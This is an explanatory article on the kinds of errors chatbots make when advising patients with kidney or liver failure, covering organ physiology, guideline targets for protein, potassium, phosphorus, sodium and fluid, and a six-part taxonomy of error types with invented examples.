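# Errors in chatbot medical advice for patients with kidney or liver failure

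## What are kidney and liver failure, and what counts as a chatbot error?

In kidney or liver failure, the organ can no longer clean the blood well enough to keep a person well. Patients have to follow different rules about food and medicines from other people, and those rules change as the disease advances. Some of these patients, and some of the clinicians who treat them, now ask questions of chatbots such as ChatGPT. These chatbots are built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce answers word by word. A wrong answer that a healthy person could follow without harm can injure these patients, because the failed organ can no longer compensate for the mistake.

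The right answer to "How much protein should I eat?" depends on the health of the person asking, which a chatbot can't determine from the question alone. For a healthy adult, the long-standing allowance is about 0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight per day (g/kg/day), and eating a fair amount more does no obvious damage. A patient with chronic kidney disease (CKD), meaning lasting kidney damage or reduced filtering, is usually told to stay near 0.8. If that patient starts dialysis, the target rises above 1 g/kg/day because the treatment removes some of the building blocks of protein from the blood. In cirrhosis, advanced scarring of the liver, the target is higher still, around 1.2 to 1.5 g/kg/day, because the disease causes muscle loss. For someone who weighs 70 kg, these answers range from 56 to 105 grams a day.

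### The kidneys, CKD and dialysis

The kidneys are two fist-sized organs below the rib cage, each with about a million filtering units. *Your Kidneys & How They Work*, a patient guide from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK), describes two filtering steps. Blood first enters a cluster of tiny vessels called the glomerulus, whose thin walls let water, wastes and small molecules through but hold back blood cells and proteins. The filtered fluid then runs down a tubule, and a neighbouring blood vessel takes back almost all of the water, along with the minerals and nutrients the body needs. The remaining fluid becomes urine. The kidneys filter about 150 quarts (140 litres) a day, but only one or two quarts leave the body.

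The kidneys also remove acid, make several hormones and keep sodium, potassium, calcium and phosphorus within narrow limits. Potassium is the clearest example of why diet matters. A healthy person who eats a lot of it passes the surplus in urine within hours. In a patient whose kidneys barely filter, the surplus stays in the blood, and at high enough levels it can stop the heart. The kidneys remove many drugs too, so an ordinary dose repeated every day can build up to a toxic level in these patients.

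Doctors track the decline with the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Those 150 quarts a day equal roughly 100 millilitres a minute. Laboratories rarely measure GFR directly and instead estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The main international guideline body, Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes, prefers to add a second blood marker, cystatin C, when a result is available, because the two together give a more accurate estimate. This matters for people who have lost muscle, as many with cirrhosis have. They make less creatinine, so an estimate based on creatinine alone makes their kidneys look healthier than they are.

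CKD means kidney damage, or a GFR below 60, that has lasted more than three months. The guideline body KDIGO (2024) tells clinicians to test for both by measuring GFR and checking the urine for the protein albumin. The stages are based on GFR, and Lippincott NursingCenter's *Lippincott Nursing Pocket Card* (2024) lists them for nurses. The GFR units adjust for body size, using 1.73 square metres as the standard body surface area.

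| Stage | GFR (mL/min/1.73 m²) | Kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 or more | Normal or high |
| 2 | 60–89 | Mildly decreased |
| 3a | 45–59 | Mildly to moderately decreased |
| 3b | 30–44 | Moderately to severely decreased |
| 4 | 15–29 | Severely decreased |
| 5 | Below 15 | Kidney failure |

In stages 1 and 2, a diagnosis requires a sign of kidney damage besides the GFR. A patient who types "I have stage 3 kidney disease" could have a GFR anywhere in a range whose top is about twice its bottom.

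Dialysis cleans the blood when the kidneys cannot. In haemodialysis, a machine pumps blood through an artificial filter, typically in three sessions a week of about four hours each. In peritoneal dialysis, the patient runs fluid into the abdomen every day, lets wastes cross the abdominal lining into it, and drains it. Neither does nearly as much as a working kidney. Haemodialysis on the usual schedule runs for 12 of the 168 hours in a week, and potassium and water build up between sessions. Patients on dialysis therefore often still have to limit potassium, salt and fluid tightly, though they need more protein than before they started. Stage 5 alone does not determine how much protein a patient needs, because two patients with a GFR of 10 need different advice if only one is on dialysis.

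### The liver and cirrhosis

Liver failure can develop within days, for instance after a paracetamol overdose. More often it develops slowly, as scar tissue replaces working liver. According to BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, as the liver loses cells it loses its ability to make proteins, break down toxins, store nutrients, and clear bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice.

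The remaining liver cells may cope for years. Doctors call this compensated cirrhosis, and a patient can have it without knowing. It becomes decompensated when a major complication appears. Most of these complications result from high pressure in the portal vein, which carries blood from the stomach, intestines, spleen and pancreas to the liver. Scar tissue slows that flow and raises the pressure. As NIDDK explains, veins in the gullet and stomach then swell and may burst, and fluid collects in the abdomen. This fluid, called ascites, can become infected, which is an emergency.

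Hepatic encephalopathy is the complication of liver failure most directly related to diet. Gut bacteria produce ammonia, partly from protein, and a healthy liver turns it into something harmless. A failing liver lets ammonia and other substances reach the brain, and the patient becomes forgetful, then confused, and in the worst cases comatose. Doctors once restricted protein to reduce ammonia, but they have largely stopped because muscle also removes ammonia and patients who get too little protein lose muscle. A patient in the early stages of encephalopathy may already be thinking unclearly when using a chatbot, which makes it harder to notice a strange answer.

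Clinicians judge the severity of cirrhosis by its complications and by scores such as Child-Pugh, which combines three blood results with the presence of ascites and encephalopathy. Cirrhosis has no single measure equivalent to GFR in CKD. Some patients have both diseases, since advanced cirrhosis can impair the kidneys, and for them the kidney and liver rules on protein conflict.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

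*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (Unger, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, explains that an LLM works by predicting the most probable sequence of words. Given the question and whatever it has written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts a huge body of writing well, then adjust it further towards answers that people rate highly. Nothing in this process requires the answer to be true for the person asking. The model predicts a protein target as it does any other word, so a wrong number can read as smoothly as the right one. The training text also contains old guidelines as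 well as new ones, and advice for healthy adults is far more common in print than advice for people on dialysis. Many current chatbots search the web or reason through intermediate steps before they reply, which removes some mistakes, but they still generate the reply word by word.

Asking a chatbot the same question again is a weak check on its answer. For a 2023 paper, Rawashdeh and colleagues asked the version of ChatGPT then available four questions about kidney transplant treatment. Unger and colleagues report that the answers were nearly identical from one session to the next and that all four contained errors.

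### How many people ask

About a third of American adults use chatbots for health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center in late June 2026, and 34% said they used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. 22% used one to learn about treatments and 20% to help understand lab results. In March, KFF, a US health policy research organisation, had found in its *Poll* (2026) that a similar share, 32%, had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

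More than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). That is up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, which 65,689 American adults had agreed to share. One in ten conversations was mainly about health, more than for any other subject, and 49% of the people had at least one conversation in which health was a main or secondary subject.

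It is much less clear how many of these people have failing kidneys or livers, because Pew breaks down its results by age, race, education and income, but not by diagnosis. CKD is mostly a disease of later life, and only 17% of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots for health, compared with 44% of those under 30. The patients most at risk may therefore use them less, though their children may well be asking on their behalf. In the survey, 95% of users found the information at least somewhat helpful. That is weak evidence of accuracy, since someone who has to ask for a potassium limit is unlikely to notice if the answer is wrong.

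A lot of health advice also doesn't look like health advice. Even a soup recipe is a medical matter for a patient on dialysis. OpenAI found that when it gave early testers a separate space for health, more than 70% of their health conversations still took place outside it, and it gives the example of someone planning meals or looking for recipes.

### Six types of error

The table sorts wrong answers by what went wrong, with an invented example of each.

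| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The statement is untrue for anyone | A chatbot lists bananas among low-potassium foods |
| Superseded advice | The statement was standard once and no longer is | A chatbot tells a patient with hepatic encephalopathy to cut out protein |
| Right rule for the wrong patient | The statement is correct, but for another disease or stage | A patient on dialysis gets the 0.8 g/kg/day meant for CKD before dialysis |
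| Wrong arithmetic | The rule is correct and the sum is not | At 0.8 g/kg/day, a chatbot gives a 60 kg patient 84 grams of protein instead of 48 |
| Omission | The answer leaves out something the patient needed | A chatbot suggests a salt substitute to a patient with CKD and never mentions that many contain potassium |
| Missed urgency | The answer treats an emergency as routine | A patient with ascites reports fever and belly pain, and the chatbot suggests rest and a doctor's visit next week |

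A single answer can contain several of these errors, and reviewers will sometimes disagree about how to classify them. The distinctions still matter because a test that catches one type can miss another. A false fact is the easiest to find because a reviewer can look it up. An answer that gives the right rule for the wrong patient can pass that check, since every sentence in it may be true. Only someone who knows the patient can see the error. The chatbot could ask for the missing details, or it could have access to the patient's records. Since July 2026, OpenAI has let ChatGPT users in the United States connect their medical records, which could in principle supply the missing GFR. The company warns that connected records may be incomplete or out of date, and may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking.

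Omission and missed urgency are hard to catch for a different reason. The answer contains no false statement for a reviewer to find. Both are errors of omission in the broad sense, because the harm comes from what the answer leaves out, whereas an error of commission states something wrong. Reviewers have to compare the answer with their own idea of a complete one, and those ideas differ.

It can also be hard to say whether advice has been superseded, because experts do not always agree on what has replaced it. The nephrology journal club NephJC is openly sceptical about protein restriction in CKD in *The KDIGO 2024 CKD Guidelines*, noting that most of the supporting data predate the wide use of drugs since shown in trials to slow the disease. KDIGO nonetheless advises patients whose CKD is at risk of progressing to keep their protein intake below 1.3 g/kg/day, and offers some adults a much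 stricter diet with supplements. A chatbot that dismisses protein limits for a patient with CKD has departed from the guideline, but this may not be as serious an error as calling bananas low in potassium. A test that scores answers only by agreement with a guideline will count the two alike.

### From an error to a harmed patient

An error is a fault in a text, whether or not anybody reads it. Potential harm is reviewers' judgement of what would plausibly happen if a patient acted on the text, often rated on a severity scale. Observed harm is harm that actually happened to a person.

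The salt substitute example shows how error, potential harm and observed harm differ. The missing potassium warning is an error as soon as the chatbot gives its answer. The answer is potentially harmful if a kidney specialist judges that a patient with stage 4 CKD who followed it could develop a dangerous heart rhythm. For observed harm, a patient has to follow the suggestion, use enough of the product, and have kidneys too weak to clear the extra potassium. A blood test then has to show the rise, and a clinician has to ask what changed and learn that a chatbot was involved.

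Research so far is mostly at the first of these levels. Unger and colleagues searched the literature in July 2024 and found 23 studies of conversational LLMs in kidney medicine, 13 of them on patient education and only two on diet. Most of the 23 compared a chatbot's text with a reference, such as a specialist's ratings, a clinical guideline or a hospital's diet handbook. Such comparisons are a sound way to find errors, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone is harmed.

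Counts of potential harm also tend to be too high, while counts of observed harm tend to be too low. Potential harm is counted as if every patient followed the advice, so the count includes many cases in which a real patient would have ignored it or checked with a nurse. Observed harm is missed whenever nobody asks about the chatbot, and in these patients there is nearly always another explanation, such as stage 4 CKD in someone with high potassium.

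## What should these patients eat, and what can wrong advice do?

Kidney and liver patients may have to watch protein, potassium, phosphorus, sodium and fluid at once. Advice about protein is the easiest to get wrong, because too much protein harms some of these patients and too little harms others. A mistake about potassium can kill within hours or days, while a mistake about phosphorus usually takes years to cause harm.

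### Protein targets in CKD

Two guidelines, KDOQI and KDIGO, set most of the protein targets for CKD, and they disagree. The National Kidney Foundation (2020) issued the American one, KDOQI, with the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics and named it after the foundation's Kidney Disease Outcomes Quality Initiative. According to the review *Low-Protein Diets, Malnutrition, and Bone Metabolism in Chronic Kidney Disease*, KDOQI recommends 0.55 to 0.60 g/kg/day for adults in stages 3 to 5 who are not on dialysis and do not have diabetes, and 0.6 to 0.8 g/kg/day for those with diabetes. It also allows a diet of 0.28 to 0.43 g/kg/day with keto-acid analogues, supplements the body can turn into some of the building blocks of protein without taking in more nitrogen. KDIGO suggests 0.8 g/kg/day for adults in the same stages, with or without diabetes.

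For a patient who weighs 70 kg, the gap between 0.6 and 0.8 is 14 grams of protein a day, or about two eggs. KDIGO and KDOQI differ more in how sure they are. The National Kidney Foundation's *Guideline on Nutrition in CKD*, a draft for public comment, explains the grading system they both use. Level 1 means "we recommend" and level 2 means the weaker "we suggest", while a letter from A (high) to D (very low) rates the quality of the evidence. KDIGO's 0.8 is graded 2C, a weak suggestion based on low-quality evidence. *Dos and Don'ts in Kidney Nutrition*, written by an expert panel, points out that KDOQI's stricter target is graded 1A, the highest grade. KDOQI's literature search ended in December 2016, but few large trials of protein restriction have appeared since, so the disagreement is mostly about how to interpret the older trials.

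Other specialists have taken positions in between. The International Society of Renal Nutrition and Metabolism proposed 0.6 to 0.8 g/kg/day for all these patients, aiming for the lower end. In *Dietary Protein Intake Recommendations for Patients with Non-Dialysis-Dependent CKD*, Kovesdy, Brunori and colleagues consider anything below 0.6 too little, and most of KDOQI's range falls below that. A chatbot that answers either 0.6 or 0.8 therefore agrees with a major guideline.

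The conditions attached to the low numbers matter more than the choice between them. KDOQI's target is for metabolically stable patients who are closely supervised and eat enough calories, which means more than 30 kcal/kg/day, or 2,100 kcal a day for a 70 kg patient. A patient who eats less than that burns protein for fuel and loses muscle. KDIGO tells clinicians not to prescribe low-protein diets to unstable patients, to consider higher targets for older adults who are frail or have lost muscle, and not to restrict protein in children, because this can stunt their growth. A chatbot that tells a patient to eat 42 grams of protein a day without mentioning these conditions makes an error of omission, even if 42 grams is the right amount.

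Even official material loses some of the detail. KDIGO's guideline for clinicians suggests *maintaining* a protein intake of 0.8 g/kg/day, but its summary for patients (KDIGO, 2025) says 0.8 or less, which turns a target into an upper limit. A patient eating 0.4 g/kg/day without supplements would comply with the summary but be at real risk of malnutrition.

Once dialysis starts, the KDOQI protein target rises to 1.0 to 1.2 g/kg/day. This is a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence for haemodialysis, and it rests on expert opinion for peritoneal dialysis. Researchers apply the range differently. *Dietary intake patterns and KDOQI guideline compliance among hemodialysis patients in Bangladesh* used 1.2 as its main threshold, for comparison with older studies, and 1.0 as the acceptable minimum. Advice to eat 70 grams of protein a day would meet the guideline for a 70 kg patient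 but fall 14 grams short of that study's main threshold.

These numbers are unlikely to change soon. KDIGO calls its 2024 edition the current global standard. It is updating the chapter that contains the diet advice, but the update concerns new evidence on drugs.

### Protein targets in cirrhosis

The liver guidelines agree much more closely. *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a marking scheme for chatbot answers based on guidelines from the European Society for Clinical Nutrition and Metabolism (ESPEN), the European Association for the Study of the Liver (EASL) and the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases (AASLD). The protein target was approximately 1.2 to 1.5 g/kg/day. According to *Role of Nutrition in the Management of Chronic Liver Disease*, ESPEN recommends 1.2 g/kg/day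 in compensated cirrhosis and 1.5 for patients who are malnourished or have lost muscle. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings of malnutrition in about 20% of patients with compensated cirrhosis and more than half of those with decompensated disease, so the higher figure applies to many patients.

The ESPEN edition in question is the *ESPEN Guideline on Clinical Nutrition in Liver Disease* by Plauth, Bernal and colleagues (2019). A guideline from Germany's association of medical societies (AWMF, 2024) revises and extends it. A guideline from the American College of Gastroenterology (ACG, 2025) calls for adequate protein and warns against unnecessary restriction.

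The protein target also depends on which body weight the patient uses to calculate it. Ascites can add many kilograms of fluid, which does not increase protein needs, so dietitians use ideal weight or an estimate of dry weight. One common method subtracts 5% of body weight for mild fluid retention, 10% for moderate and 15% for severe, plus another 5% if both legs are swollen to the knee. A patient with moderate ascites who weighs 70 kg has a dry weight of about 63 kg, so the target falls from 84–105 grams to 76–95 grams. A chatbot that multiplies correctly from the wrong weight will overshoot by about a tenth, a much smaller error than using the target for the wrong disease.

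The table gives the targets in grams for a patient whose true weight is 70 kg.

| Patient | Guideline | Target (g/kg/day) | Grams a day at 70 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKD stages 3–5, no diabetes | KDOQI | 0.55–0.60 | 39–42 |
| CKD stages 3–5, with diabetes | KDOQI | 0.6–0.8 | 42–56 |
| CKD stages 3–5 | KDIGO | 0.8 | 56 |
| Haemodialysis | KDOQI | 1.0–1.2 | 70–84 |
| Compensated cirrhosis | ESPEN | 1.2 | 84 |
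| Cirrhosis with malnutrition or muscle loss | ESPEN | 1.5 | 105 |

A cooked chicken breast of 150 grams contains about 45 grams of protein. It would use up the whole daily protein allowance of the patient in the first row, but less than half the allowance of the patient in the last row.

Some mix-ups do no harm. For example, a patient with compensated cirrhosis who follows the upper protein target for dialysis patients still eats the right amount. The dangerous mix-ups give a patient at one end of the table the protein target from the other end.

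### Too much protein in CKD before dialysis

Suppose a 70 kg man with stage 4 CKD follows the protein target for a malnourished patient with cirrhosis. He would eat 105 grams of protein a day. KDIGO suggests 56 grams for someone his weight, and its upper limit of 1.3 g/kg/day works out to 91 grams.

His body cannot store the surplus protein. The liver converts its nitrogen to urea, which the kidneys must remove. Protein is about 16% nitrogen, so each gram he burns yields roughly a third of a gram of urea. At 56 grams of protein he makes about 19 grams of urea a day, and at 105 grams he makes about 36. Once his blood urea settles, it equals the rate of production divided by the clearance, which is the volume of blood the kidneys clear of urea per unit of time. His clearance is already low and hardly changes, so his blood urea nearly doubles. A healthy person's level also nearly doubles on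 the same diet, but from a much lower starting point.

Urea is only a marker for a group of wastes. Animal protein also brings acid and phosphorus, which is why Thomas Addis was already proposing low-protein diets for kidney patients in the 1930s. The acid also does damage, because bone and muscle have to neutralise what the kidneys leave behind, according to *Nutritional Intervention and Musculoskeletal Health in Chronic Kidney Disease*. Gut bacteria make further toxins from protein. *Gut microbiota-liver-kidney axis in diabetic kidney disease* summarises a study by Gryp and colleagues that compared 141 patients with CKD with 14 healthy people. Blood levels of these toxins rose as the disease advanced while the amounts in stool stayed level, which suggests that the kidneys were clearing less and the gut was not making more. In late CKD the accumulated wastes cause nausea, itching and poor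 appetite, and a large increase in protein can bring these on within days or weeks.

The other supposed harm of a high-protein diet is slower. A protein-rich meal widens the small artery that feeds each glomerulus, one of the kidney's filters, so pressure and filtration both rise. In a damaged kidney, the surviving filters are already under raised pressure, and in theory years of extra pressure scar them.

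The largest test of this theory was the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) trial, which Klahr and colleagues published in 1994. It followed 840 adults for an average of 2.2 years. In one part, 585 patients with a GFR of 25 to 55 ate either a usual diet (1.3 g/kg/day of protein) or a low-protein diet (0.58 g/kg/day). In the other, 255 patients with a GFR of 13 to 24 ate either the low-protein diet or a very-low-protein diet (0.28 g/kg/day) with a keto-acid supplement.

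Neither part of the trial showed a clear benefit from restricting protein. In the larger part, the projected fall in GFR over three years was 12.1 mL/min on the usual diet and 10.9 on the low-protein diet, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients on the low-protein diet lost more GFR in the first four months, then declined about 28% more slowly than the others. Supporters of restriction consider the early drop harmless, because lowering the pressure in the kidney's filters lowers GFR at once, and they think a longer trial would have shown a benefit. They may be right, but the trial was too short to show it. In the smaller part, the very strict diet slowed the yearly decline from 4.4 to 3.6 mL/min, but this difference was not statistically significant either. When Menon and colleagues followed those 255 patients for years afterwards, they found no clear delay in kidney failure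 and nearly twice the death rate among patients assigned to the very strict diet.

Patients in diet trials also don't follow their assigned diets perfectly. In MDRD, patients on the usual diet ate about 1.1 g/kg/day of protein and those on the low-protein diet ate nearly 0.8, so the diets differed less than planned. The trial enrolled few people with diabetes. *Novel Insights into Diabetic Kidney Disease* reports that the trials KDIGO analysed showed no significant gain in kidney function when people with diabetes ate less than 0.8 g/kg/day.

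None of this shows that protein harms healthy kidneys. A review covered by AJMC (2025), an American managed-care journal, found that a high-protein diet may not harm healthy people, but that people with reduced kidney function may be more vulnerable. In six cohorts with 148,051 participants, those who ate more protein were 18% less likely to develop CKD, though people who eat well also tend to be healthier in other ways. For the man with stage 4 CKD, a few months at 105 grams would probably reduce his kidney function only slightly. The build-up of waste, acid and phosphorus is a more immediate danger to him.

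### Too little protein on dialysis

The opposite mistake is to leave a patient on the pre-dialysis diet after dialysis begins. A 70 kg woman on haemodialysis who followed the KDOQI protein target for CKD before dialysis would eat 42 grams of protein a day, when her target is 70 to 84 grams.

A haemodialysis session removes roughly 6 to 12 grams of amino acids, the building blocks of protein, because they pass through the filter along with the waste. With three sessions a week, that averages 3 to 5 grams a day, which explains only a small part of the rise in the protein target. Peritoneal dialysis removes more, typically 5 to 15 grams of whole protein a day. The rest of the extra need comes from the illness. Contact between blood and the dialysis filter causes inflammation, acid builds up between sessions, and both make the body break down muscle. Many patients also eat poorly. The main reason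 for restricting protein was to delay dialysis, which no longer applies once dialysis has started.

She would lose about 140 grams of muscle a day if muscle, which is about one-fifth protein, had to supply the missing 28 grams. She actually loses much less because the body burns less protein when it gets less, but a patient with inflammation adapts poorly. Over weeks and months she grows weaker. This condition, called protein-energy wasting, is common. In *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning*, Shi, Hamdan and colleagues (2026) created simulated patients to resemble the American haemodialysis population. They assigned the condition to a third of these patients and raised their protein goal from 1.2 to 1.3 g/kg/day.

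Dialysis patients who eat less protein die at higher rates, but sicker patients also eat less, so the association does not prove that the diet causes the deaths. No trial comparable to MDRD has compared protein intakes of 0.6 and 1.2 g/kg/day in these patients. The physiological case that low intake harms them is still convincing, and hardly any specialist would consider such a trial ethical.

Blood tests can look better as a patient's wasting gets worse, because creatinine falls with muscle mass, as it does in cirrhosis, and urea falls with protein intake.

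### Too little protein in cirrhosis

A patient with cirrhosis who follows the protein target for CKD eats 42 or 56 grams of protein a day instead of 84 to 105. One who follows the old advice for hepatic encephalopathy may eat almost none. The harm comes from muscle loss, which starts with how a damaged liver handles a night without food.

A healthy liver stores enough carbohydrate to keep blood sugar steady until morning, but a scarred liver stores less and runs out early. The body then makes sugar from amino acids, as *Update on the Therapeutic Management of Hepatic Encephalopathy* describes, and it gets them by breaking down muscle, which releases ammonia. Muscle normally takes ammonia out of the blood by binding it into the amino acid glutamine, so a patient who eats too little protein produces ammonia and also loses muscle that helps remove it.

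For patients with cirrhosis, the timing of food matters as well as the amount. Guidelines advise small meals every few hours and a snack late in the evening. In a 12-month trial published in 2008, Plank and colleagues randomly assigned 103 patients with cirrhosis to take the same 710 kcal supplement either by day or at night. Only the patients who took it at night gained body protein. A chatbot that recommends intermittent fasting to a patient with cirrhosis and fatty liver disease, perhaps for weight loss, is giving dangerous advice even if the daily protein total is correct.

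The now-superseded advice to restrict protein began with a small group of surgical patients. Before modern treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet, surgeons relieved the pressure by joining the portal vein to a large vein beyond the liver. Blood from the gut then bypassed the liver and carried its ammonia into the general circulation. *Role of Nutrition in the Management of Hepatic Encephalopathy* reports that a diet of 0 to 40 grams of protein a day reduced encephalopathy in these patients. Doctors later extended the diet, without a trial, to everyone with cirrhosis and encephalopathy.

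In that 2004 trial, Córdoba and colleagues enrolled 30 patients hospitalized with an episode of hepatic encephalopathy. One group received 1.2 g/kg/day of protein from the start, while the other began with none and increased to 1.2 in steps. According to the review *Hepatic Encephalopathy*, the researchers fed all patients through a nasal tube for two weeks, which controlled how much each patient got, and the assessors did not know which diet a patient was on. The episodes followed the same course in both groups, but the restricted patients broke down more of their own protein.

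Thirty patients are too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction, and two weeks are too short to show the effects of a year of protein restriction at home. *Update on the Therapeutic Management of Hepatic Encephalopathy* treats the low-protein diet as definitively shown to be harmful, which is more than the trial established. The trial showed that starting with normal protein caused no visible harm when patients were most vulnerable, and a treatment that causes muscle loss needs some benefit to justify it. Current guidelines have followed that reasoning. Awad, in *Malnutrition and Nutritional Recommendations in Liver Disease*, summarises the American College of Gastroenterology's position as no protein restriction in chronic liver disease, with a preference for plant protein in patients who have encephalopathy and need supplements.

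### Potassium, salt substitutes and star fruit

Errors about potassium take effect fastest because so little of the body's potassium is in the blood. About 98% of it is inside cells. In a 70 kg adult, the fluid outside the cells contains only about 56 millimoles, or 2.2 grams, which is less than many people eat in a day. After a potassium-rich meal, insulin and other hormones move the surplus into cells within an hour or so, which protects the heart until the kidneys can excrete it. This still works at least partly in kidney failure, but the kidneys can then excrete very little of the surplus. The colon removes a little, which is one reason constipation is risky for these patients.

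The heart depends on the difference in potassium between the inside and outside of its cells. As the level outside rises from about 4 towards 6 or 7 millimoles a litre, that difference shrinks, electrical signals travel more slowly, and the heart can beat irregularly or stop. Patients often feel nothing beforehand, or only some weakness. If a patient's potassium is already close to a dangerous level, one large dose of potassium can disrupt the heartbeat within hours, but more often the level rises over several days.

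Shi and colleagues set daily potassium limits of between 1,800 and 3,120 mg for their simulated haemodialysis patients. Patients who have three sessions a week go about a day longer without dialysis during one of the gaps, and potassium and fluid both build up over that time. Foley and colleagues (2011) studied 32,065 American haemodialysis patients and found 22.1 deaths per 100 person-years on the day after the long gap, compared with 18.0 on other days. They could not separate the effect of potassium from that of fluid in their data.

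Many patients with kidney or liver failure take drugs that raise potassium. The blood pressure drugs that KDIGO recommends for many people with CKD reduce how much potassium the kidneys excrete, and KDIGO advises checking potassium within two to four weeks of starting one. Patients with ascites often take spironolactone, a diuretic that makes the kidneys retain potassium, which puts them at risk even if their kidney test results look normal.

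Salt substitutes contain less sodium than table salt because some or all of the sodium chloride is replaced with potassium chloride, which is 52% potassium by weight. Five grams of pure potassium chloride, about a teaspoon, contain 2,600 mg of potassium, a full day's allowance for many dialysis patients. If all of it stayed outside the cells of a 70 kg adult, blood potassium would rise from 4 to nearly 9 mmol/L. In practice, cells take up most of it, but a person who uses the product at every meal keeps adding more.

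For most other people, a salt substitute is good advice. In a trial of 20,995 people in rural China, Neal and colleagues (2021) found that a mix of 75% sodium chloride and 25% potassium chloride reduced strokes by 14%. The trial excluded people with serious kidney disease. These patients are among the most likely to ask a chatbot how to cut down on salt, because their doctors tell them to, and a salt substitute can kill them.

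The main danger of star fruit for patients with kidney failure is a nerve poison called caramboxin, rather than potassium. Healthy kidneys remove the poison before most people notice any effect, but in kidney failure it reaches the brain. Neto and colleagues (2003) described 32 patients with kidney failure who fell ill after eating the fruit or drinking its juice. Nearly all had persistent hiccups, about two-thirds became confused or agitated, and about a fifth had seizures. Symptoms usually start within hours, and some of the patients died. Haemodialysis clears the poison, but someone has to ask about the fruit to identify the cause. A chatbot could cause this poisoning by suggesting a tropical fruit salad that includes star fruit to a patient on dialysis.

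Too much caution about potassium can also do harm. KDIGO advises limiting potassium-rich food only for patients in stages 3 to 5 who have had high potassium levels or are in a period of risk, and it singles out processed food, from which the body readily absorbs potassium. It advises patients with CKD in general to eat more plant foods. A blanket ban on fruit and vegetables would deprive many patients of food that is good for them and would not address the additives in ready meals.

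### Phosphorus, sodium and fluid

Phosphorus and protein come in the same foods, so a dialysis patient who eats the recommended amount of protein has trouble limiting phosphorus. A mixed diet contains roughly 13 mg of phosphorus per gram of protein, or about 1,090 mg a day for a patient who eats 84 grams of protein. The limits that Shi and colleagues took from expert opinion are about 980 mg a day for a 70 kg patient, or 840 mg if the blood level is already high. The patient can narrow the gap by eating foods such as egg white, which has plenty of protein and very little phosphorus, and by avoiding phosphate additives, which the gut absorbs almost completely. Three dialysis sessions remove less than 3,000 mg a week, but a patient who absorbs 60% of 1,000 mg a day takes in 4,200 mg. Doctors therefore prescribe binders, tablets that trap phosphorus in the gut if the patient takes them with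 food.

High phosphorus rarely causes an emergency. It prompts the parathyroid glands to release a hormone that draws calcium out of bone, and over years calcium and phosphorus settle in the walls of arteries. A patient who follows bad phosphorus advice for a week will probably be fine, but after five years may have brittle bones and stiff arteries. That delay makes the error almost impossible to trace to whoever gave the advice.

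Sodium is harmful because it makes the body retain water. Each litre of fluid outside the cells contains about 3.2 grams of sodium, and thirst makes a person drink until the concentration returns to normal. KDIGO's limit for CKD is 2 grams of sodium a day, the amount in 5 grams of salt. At that intake, a haemodialysis patient who passes no urine gains 4 grams of sodium and about 1.3 litres of water over two days between sessions. At 3.4 grams a day, a typical American intake, the patient gains just over 2 litres in two days and more than 3 litres over the three-day gap. The extra fluid raises blood pressure, strains the heart and can fill the lungs, so a patient who eats salty food for a weekend may need emergency care.

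This also explains why a fluid limit on its own tends to fail. The simulated patients in the study by Shi and colleagues had an average limit of about 1.2 litres a day, which is very hard to keep to on a salty diet. However, a few kidney diseases make the body lose too much sodium, and KDIGO notes that restricting salt is usually wrong for those patients.

In cirrhosis with ascites, the kidneys retain sodium because the diseased circulation triggers the body's response to low blood volume. Doctors usually advise these patients, too, to limit sodium to about 2 grams a day, but patients may eat less when their food is bland. In one study of 120 outpatients with ascites, only 31% kept to a 2-gram diet, and those who did ate 20% fewer calories than the rest. For a patient who is losing muscle, the harm of eating less outweighs the benefit of restricting sodium. The American College of Gastroenterology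 declined to recommend for or against strict sodium restriction in patients who take diuretics, so a chatbot that recommends relaxing the limit for a patient who has stopped eating can be right.

Fluid limits need even more care. Most patients with ascites can drink normally, and doctors restrict water mainly when the sodium level in the blood is very low. Liu and colleagues list fluid restriction without a proper reason as a potentially harmful mistake. Combined with diuretics, fluid restriction can dehydrate the patient within days and injure kidneys that were working. A chatbot that gives a patient with ascites the fluid limit from a dialysis leaflet makes the same mistake as one that copies the leaflet's protein target.

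### When a patient has both cirrhosis and CKD

Protein targets conflict for patients with both kidney and liver disease. For a patient with a dry weight of 70 kg, the liver guidelines recommend 84 to 105 grams a day, while KDIGO suggests 56 grams for CKD and KDOQI suggests 42 grams or less if the patient has no diabetes.

KDIGO's protein advice makes no special provision for cirrhosis, but parts of it point towards the higher range recommended for liver patients. It excludes metabolically unstable patients from low-protein diets, which would cover many people with decompensated cirrhosis, and it supports higher targets for frail older adults. KDIGO advises people at risk of progression to avoid more than 1.3 g/kg/day, which leaves a narrow overlap with the liver range, between 84 and 91 grams a day for this patient. Liver guidance once took kidney function into account too. *Nutrition Assessment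 and Management in Patients with Cirrhosis and Cognitive Impairment* reports that ESPEN's 1997 guideline recommended 1 to 1.5 g/kg/day, depending on kidney function and how decompensated the patient was.

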